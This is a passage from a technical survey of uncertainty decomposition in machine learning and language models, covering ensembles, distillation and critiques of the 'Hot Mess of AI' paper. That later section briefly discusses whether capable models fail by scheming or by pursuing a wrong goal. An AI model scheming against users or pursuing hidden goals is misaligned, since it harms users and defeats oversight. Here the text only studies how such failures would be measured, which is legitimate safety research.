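The benchmark also covers active learning. If the estimate of epistemic uncertainty measures the uncertainty that more data can remove, choosing examples by it should work best. On two tabular data sets, networks started with 1,000 labelled examples and received 1,000 more in each of ten rounds. Choosing examples by total uncertainty consistently worked better than by epistemic uncertainty. No method beat an ordinary network trained on the examples with the smallest gap between its two most probable labels, and most did no better than an ordinary network with randomly chosen examples.

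On CIFAR-10, ensembles did best, mainly because they were better predictors. Even with randomly chosen examples, they matched an ordinary network that chose its examples by the gap rule. Total uncertainty again did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty, though the difference was smaller than on one of the tabular sets. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric estimates are high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are useful. Bickford Smith and co-authors, however, had found that mutual information chose better examples than entropy. Hofman and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from a single data set, and add that a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty could fail at this task even if the principle is sound.

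The two estimates do separate as expected in one demonstration. An adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that learns from one example at a time, received a stream of data whose inputs suddenly moved to a new region. The epistemic estimate jumped and then fell as examples accumulated, while the aleatoric estimate stayed high because the labels in the new region were noisy. A decision tree essentially counts labels within each region, so it is much closer to the coin example than a neural network is.

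Ensembles have also done well in image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) paired many aleatoric methods with many epistemic ones and scored how far each pair mixed the two kinds of uncertainty. The score is a proxy based on how well each estimate does relative to the other. Ensembles consistently scored better, and an ensemble of ordinary softmax networks performed remarkably well on every task.

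*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) gives a case in which the two estimates don't move together. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can interpret, then uses them to predict the label. The epistemic estimate is the variance across an ensemble, and the aleatoric estimate is a separate, learned measure of ambiguity. The epistemic estimate was higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, but the aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for both. The two estimates also led to different choices of which predicted concepts to replace with the correct ones. The aleatoric estimate tracked human disagreement only on data sets that included labels for that disagreement, which is consistent with the argument that the noise can't be determined from single labels.

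Repeated labels also make it possible to test epistemic claims without a proxy. Hofman and colleagues used the CIFAR-10H annotations to check how often the annotators' label distribution lay inside the set that a credal method predicted. Methods with higher coverage needed larger, and therefore less informative, sets. One could run the same check on retrained networks by counting how often the annotators' distribution falls inside the confidence region that Gruber and Buettner construct from the variance. Since that region surrounds the central prediction, frequent misses would suggest bias, provided the annotators' frequencies are a good estimate of p.

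## Applying the decomposition to language models

A language model is a classifier whose labels are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for each possible next token. The decomposition therefore applies unchanged to next-token prediction, and the noise is the entropy of the true next-token distribution.

The decomposition is harder to use in practice, because few people can afford to train a large model even twice. People also care about whole answers, which can differ in wording and still mean the same thing. A language model usually samples each token from its predicted probabilities, so even a fixed model can give different answers to the same question.

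This last kind of randomness is easy to confuse with the variance term, which measures how the prediction q would change with retraining. Suppose a model has learned that a coin is fair and assigns a probability of one half each to heads and tails. Its prediction q equals p, so it has nothing left to learn about the coin. If someone asks it to call the toss many times, it will answer "heads" only about half of the time. These answers vary because they are sampled from q, and this variation does not count toward the variance term because q stays the same.

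The scatter also depends on the temperature, a number that divides the logits before sampling. A model that answers "yes" 75% of the time at a temperature of 1 answers "yes" 90% of the time at 0.5, and almost always at temperatures near zero. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever it has learned stays the same.

The variance formula applies to any set of predictions, so the meaning of the result depends on what varied between them.

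| What varies | What the variance measures |
|---|---|
| Training data and seed | The full variance term |
| Seed only | The seed variance |
| Only the last part of training | How much that part can still change the predictions |
| Wording or examples in the prompt | Sensitivity to the prompt |
| Random sampling from one model | Inconsistency between answers |

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty "too crude" for language models, partly because random variation in prompts adds to the uncertainty about the answer.

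### How much an ensemble can reveal

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, stay closest to retraining. They mostly compare models that differ only in their seed, and ask how much of the excess loss the disagreement between them can reveal. For any ensemble,

average member loss − noise = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − noise).

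The first bracket is the loss averaging removes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it the spread, or the visible part of epistemic uncertainty. The second bracket, the invisible part, is the error the ensemble still makes. If the ensemble averages logits, the spread is exactly the log-sum-exp estimate of the variance, and the invisible part is the matching estimate of the bias. To correct for the number of members, M, the paper multiplies the spread by M/(M − 1), which doubles it for an ensemble of two.

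The spread between training runs can miss almost all of a model's epistemic uncertainty. For example, suppose a model ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency in the language. Every training run would learn nearly the same frequencies, so the spread would be close to zero, even though the model uses none of the information in the context about the next token.

The study covers three families of public models with several seeds each: Pythia, Delphi and DataDecide, which has separate versions for two text collections, C4 and Dolma. It also pairs Qwen2.5 models with Qwen3 models of similar size; these pairs also differ in their training data. The researchers trained small character-level models as well. They measured the spread in 72 comparisons of public models and 35 settings of the character-level models. The test text for the public models came from an August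 2026 web crawl, to limit overlap with the training data.

They then fitted power laws in the number of parameters, N. The spread falls as N^(−γ) and the invisible part as N^(−α), so a larger γ or α means a faster fall.

| Family | Exponent of the spread, γ | Exponent of the invisible part, α |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.138 or 0.200 | 0.285 |
| DataDecide (C4) | 0.162 | 0.240 |
| DataDecide (Dolma) | 0.152 | 0.256 |
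| Qwen pairs | 0.118 | 0.276 |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 |
| Character-level models | 0.082 | 0.170 |

The paper gives both values of γ for Pythia. For the public models, a tenfold increase in size reduces the spread by 24% to 37% and the invisible part by 42% to 53%. Larger models therefore disagree less, but their disagreement makes up a larger share of the excess loss. If that share started at 20% and followed the Qwen exponents, a tenfold increase in size would raise it to about 26%.

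The invisible part, unlike the spread, can't be measured without knowing the noise. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate the noise at 0.317 nats per byte of text, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. At the central value, the invisible part fell faster than the spread in all six families, but at other values in the range, the rise in the visible share can be small. The form of the law is also uncertain. A single power law for the whole excess loss fits about as well as separate laws for the two parts. However, the single law can't hold indefinitely, because the spread would eventually exceed the total.

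As a second check, they replaced the unknown p with the predictions of a reference model, such as Qwen2.5-72B for the Qwen pairs, and used each model's KL divergence from the reference as its excess loss. The visible share again rose overall with model size. Among the larger public models, the spread also predicted which contexts had high divergence better than entropy did. But this divergence doesn't include errors that a model shares with its reference, and models trained on similar text probably share many.

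Ravanbakhsh and colleagues link the invisible part to limited capacity, meaning that no model of that size can represent the truth. The invisible part also contains any estimation bias and, when the members differ only in their seed, the data variance.

### The calibration assumption

The split into visible and invisible parts is exact for any models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues need calibration for a further step, which interprets the excess loss as missing information. If a model is calibrated, its average loss equals the average entropy of its predictions, and

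average entropy of predictions = noise + I(Y; X | q).

The last term is the mutual information between the context X and the next token Y, conditional on the prediction q. It measures the information about the next token that is in the context but not in the prediction. If the model isn't calibrated, the excess loss also includes a calibration error, which could be removed by adjusting the probabilities without extracting more information from the context.

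To test the assumption, the researchers recalibrated their models and measured the improvement on held-out text. The improvement was below 1% of the estimated excess loss for the character-level models, and below 0.34% of the total loss for 45 public checkpoints. Because these improvements are small, the assumption looks reasonable for models trained only to predict text. The test did not cover models trained further as chat assistants.

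Even with good calibration, the spread is a poor measure of how much a model would improve with more data. In the character-level models, it barely changed once the training text exceeded about 25 bytes per parameter, whereas the variance in the coin example kept falling as data was added. The spread does increase on unfamiliar material, and was higher for chess games, music notation, chemical formulas and formal proofs than for ordinary web text.

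Ensembles can also compete with larger models as predictors. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss than a single larger model trained with the same compute, but the gap generally narrowed with size. The fitted laws predict that ensembles will eventually have the lower loss, if the laws hold at sizes nobody has tested.

### Ensembles that share most of their training

A cheaper way to build an ensemble is to train one model part of the way and then continue several times, with the remaining data in a different order each time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on their character-level models. If the runs separate after a fraction s of the training, the share of the independent-seed spread that they lose is approximately

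0.857 × s^0.445.

Runs that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the spread. Even runs that separate after 2.5% of training lose about 17%, so the first steps have a lasting effect on the final model.

Many methods for large models start much later than that, training several LoRA adapters on a finished model. These adapters are small sets of additional weights that change the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. In the experiment, LoRA pairs that started from a checkpoint 62.5% of the way through training had a spread two to four times smaller than pairs that continued training all their weights from the same point. By the formula, the pairs that trained all their weights had already lost about 70% of the spread between independent models, so the adapters would have roughly 8% to 15% of it. Agreement among adapters is therefore weak evidence that independently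 trained models would agree.

Forcing the ensemble members to disagree also doesn't help. When the researchers added a penalty for agreement during training, the spread grew at every model size, but the individual models got worse by almost as much as the ensemble gained. The extra disagreement was mostly new error rather than epistemic uncertainty the models already had.

### Small models as stand-ins for a large one

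Another approach replaces copies of the large model with small models that imitate it. Some systems already speed up generation by having a small "draft" model propose several tokens at a time for the large "target" model to check. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom et al., 2026) uses several such draft models to estimate the target's epistemic uncertainty.

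They define that uncertainty in the Bayesian way, as the mutual information between the output and the target's parameters. Let q be the prediction of a randomly chosen draft, q̄ the ordinary average of the drafts' predictions, and t the target's average prediction over its posterior. Their estimate is

E[KL(q || t)] = E[KL(q || q̄)] + KL(q̄ || t).

Park and colleagues call the first term on the right the variance and the second the bias. These differ from the terms of the same name in the cross-entropy decomposition because the centre is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities instead of the normalised geometric mean, and the individual predictions come first in the KL divergence instead of second. The "variance" is therefore the ensemble mutual information. The "bias" measures how far the drafts are from the target rather than how far the target is from the true label distribution. If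 the target is confidently wrong and the drafts imitate it well, both terms are close to zero.

The method assumes that averaging over the drafts is a good substitute for averaging over the target's posterior. This is a strong assumption about models that are smaller than the target and learn from its answers. Suppose the posterior has no spread and the target predicts 0.9, but every draft predicts 0.7. The target's epistemic uncertainty is zero by the Bayesian definition, but the method estimates it at 0.154 nats, all of it because the drafts imitate the target poorly.

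In the main experiment, the target was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the six drafts had 3 billion each. The drafts learned from the target's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the best version, different drafts trained on separate portions of these answers. The researchers also trained a model to imitate t. For the "true" posterior, they added random noise to the target's weights and compared the resulting copies. The reference values therefore depend on the chosen noise, and the researchers did not retrain the target to see how its predictions would vary.

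Training the drafts on separate portions reduced the root-mean-square error of the estimate to 0.204, which is 37% lower than with untrained drafts (0.327) and 33% lower than with the best competing training method. Drafts that differed only in their starting weights had an error of 0.317, little better than untrained drafts, but they ranked the tokens by uncertainty almost as well as the best version.

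The improvement did not extend to detecting wrong answers. The trained drafts had an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.785 for the untrained drafts and 0.782 for a method that perturbs the target. By the paper's count, six 3-billion-parameter drafts need 8% more computation than the perturbation method. Drafts with 1 billion parameters need 42% less computation than that method and have an AUROC of 0.778.

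Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, use no additional models. They approximate the variance of a predicted probability by gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the probability with respect to the weights and Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights. Since Σ is unknown for a large model, they assume that all weights are equally uncertain and independent, which leaves the squared length of g. Combined with an aleatoric estimate, this predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, where plausible answers are often wrong. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the epistemic estimate was near chance. Not knowing a fact is one of the clearest cases of epistemic uncertainty, so this result seriously undermines the interpretation of the estimate as epistemic.

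### Sampling one fixed model

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses the cross-entropy decomposition for a different purpose, to study whether capable models fail systematically, as a model pursuing the wrong goal would, or inconsistently, like a "hot mess". For each question, it uses the shorter decomposition into bias and variance, with the correct answer as the one observed label and the noise assumed to be zero. It averages over different prompts and random samples from one fixed model instead of over training runs. It defines "error-incoherence" as the sum of the variances over all questions divided by the sum of the total errors.

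For multiple-choice questions, the researchers put ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and drew three answers for each set, which gave 30 samples per question. The leading models had to state a probability for every option after reasoning about the question. In the ordinary format, where a model names one option, that option got a probability of one and the others got zero. To avoid zeros, the researchers added 10⁻¹² to every probability and rescaled. For programming tasks, they used a squared error over the tests that the code should pass.

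The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also split the samples for each question at the median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

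On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. Bias and variance both fell with size, but on hard questions variance fell more slowly. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that minimises a simple function step by step, and bias clearly fell faster than variance as the models grew.

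They also averaged the probabilities from up to 32 samples by o4-mini on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples, and the bias stayed the same. As with averaging over seeds, reducing the variance this way takes computation but no new knowledge.

Hägele and colleagues say that they use the decomposition differently from the classical literature. Their variance differs from epistemic uncertainty in the retraining sense and can be either lower or higher. With a fixed prompt and a temperature near zero, a model gives practically the same answer every time, however little it knows and however much retraining would change that answer. By contrast, the model that calls coin tosses is inconsistent even though it has nothing left to learn.

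A model that lacks the knowledge to answer correctly may reason its way to a different guess each time, but it can also repeat the same wrong answer. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six models that can read images three times each on a task that required following a path and listing eight colours in order. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. Repeated sampling would give too little warning of such errors.

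Assuming zero noise also makes a model that always gives the right answer appear to have a large systematic error if the answer key is wrong. Its error-incoherence is then zero.

### Criticisms and replies

Much of the criticism concerned the word "incoherence", which the paper first used without the prefix "error". In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM argues that a share of error has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. By this definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent, even though it makes hardly any errors. RobertM also argues that the results by model size are mixed at best and don't support conclusions about superintelligent systems. A commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random,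 so a perfect player would look incoherent.

One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that the term had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein, another author, called parts of the accompanying blog post "sloppy" and revised it, but defended the paper. The measure describes the kind of errors a model makes rather than their number. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a model with little bias and some variance would be safer because its bad behaviour would be less consistent between runs and over time. Scheming against users would show up as bias. On model size, Sohl-Dickstein points out that two of the three main settings show a clear positive relationship. However, those two are the transformers that imitate an algorithm and a survey of people's opinions, so the evidence from actual language models remains mixed. The revised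 blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent".

It is easy to confuse the kind of errors a model makes with the number of errors. For example, suppose a model answers one multiple-choice question 30 times and chooses the same wrong option every time it makes an error.

| Correct answers out of 30 | Error-incoherence (cross-entropy) | Error-incoherence (squared error) |
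|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 27 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Under the squared error, error-incoherence equals the accuracy. Under the cross-entropy, it is the share of samples that differ from the most common answer, divided by the share that are wrong, so it reaches one as soon as the correct answer is clearly the most common. A model can therefore go from 18 correct answers to 27, becoming more accurate and more consistent, without its error-incoherence falling. The pattern is less extreme with stated probabilities, and totals over many questions also depend on the questions that a model always gets wrong. The calculation does not explain the result on reasoning length, because accuracy was lower on the questions with longer reasoning.

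A different objection does concern reasoning length. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the correlation between length and disagreement may come from the questions. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can support more. Longer samples would then disagree more, whichever model produced them. The split at the median length can't rule this out, because it compares long and short arguments about the same question. The correlation would still be real, but it would not show that models lose track of their goal as they reason. To investigate further, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes repeating the important information just before the model decides and seeing which errors disappear, but it reports no results.

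Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that a perfectly coherent model can also give varying answers, either because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. In one earlier study, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and their choices varied. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

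Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or an obvious good answer. They drew 20 answers per question and had another language model sort the answers into incompatible positions. The entropy over these positions averaged only 0.06 nats for leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, equivalent to about 1.06 equally common positions per question. The entropy was 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher for models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as insecure code. Graham and colleagues also report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size when applied to the raw data of Hägele and colleagues.

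The low scores suggest that ambiguity and indifference account for some of the variance in other studies. They don't prove that the leading models are coherent, because the test was designed to register only glaring contradictions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) also supports this explanation. Across six models that carried out multi-step tasks, ambiguous instructions affected consistency more than the choice of model did, although the study had only three or four tasks of each kind.

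### Comparing answers by similarity

Class probabilities are of little use for free text. "Yes", "Yes, it is" and "Correct" would count as three different labels, so two models that agree on the substance could seem to disagree completely. Gruber addresses this with kernel scores, which are proper scores that need only samples of a model's answers and a kernel. A kernel is a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two answers are.

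Let ⟨P, Q⟩ be the average similarity between a random answer from the distribution P and a random answer from Q. The squared distance between the two distributions is then

‖P − Q‖² = ⟨P, P⟩ − 2⟨P, Q⟩ + ⟨Q, Q⟩.

Statisticians call this quantity the squared maximum mean discrepancy. The kernel score equals it up to a constant that depends only on the true distribution. Because the quantity is a squared distance, the argument for the squared error also applies here. The expected score splits into noise, squared bias and variance, and the central prediction is the ordinary average of the models' answer distributions. The decomposition doesn't use a geometric mean, so an answer that one model never gives causes no infinite values.

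Suppose that 70% of people would answer "yes" to a question and 30% "no", each in many different wordings. One training run produces a model that says "yes" 90% of the time, and another produces one that says it 50% of the time. If the kernel is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the wording has no effect on the decomposition. The noise is then 0.42, the squared bias is 0 and the variance is 0.08. These are twice the values for the ordinary squared error, because the distance counts both "yes" and "no".

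Gruber's version also includes a covariance term for correlated predictions, which models with shared training data usually make. In the thesis, Gruber applies kernel scores to images, audio and text, and reports that the resulting uncertainty estimates for language models outperform the best earlier methods.

Estimating the variance between training runs with kernel scores still requires several trained models. Samples from one model give only the average similarity among its own answers, ⟨P, P⟩. Hägele and colleagues measured the spread among one model's answers to open-ended safety questions by converting each answer into a list of numbers and calculating the variance of those lists. The variance also depends on the kernel. If a kernel gives "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" a high similarity because they share most of their words, the contradiction will add very little to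 the variance.
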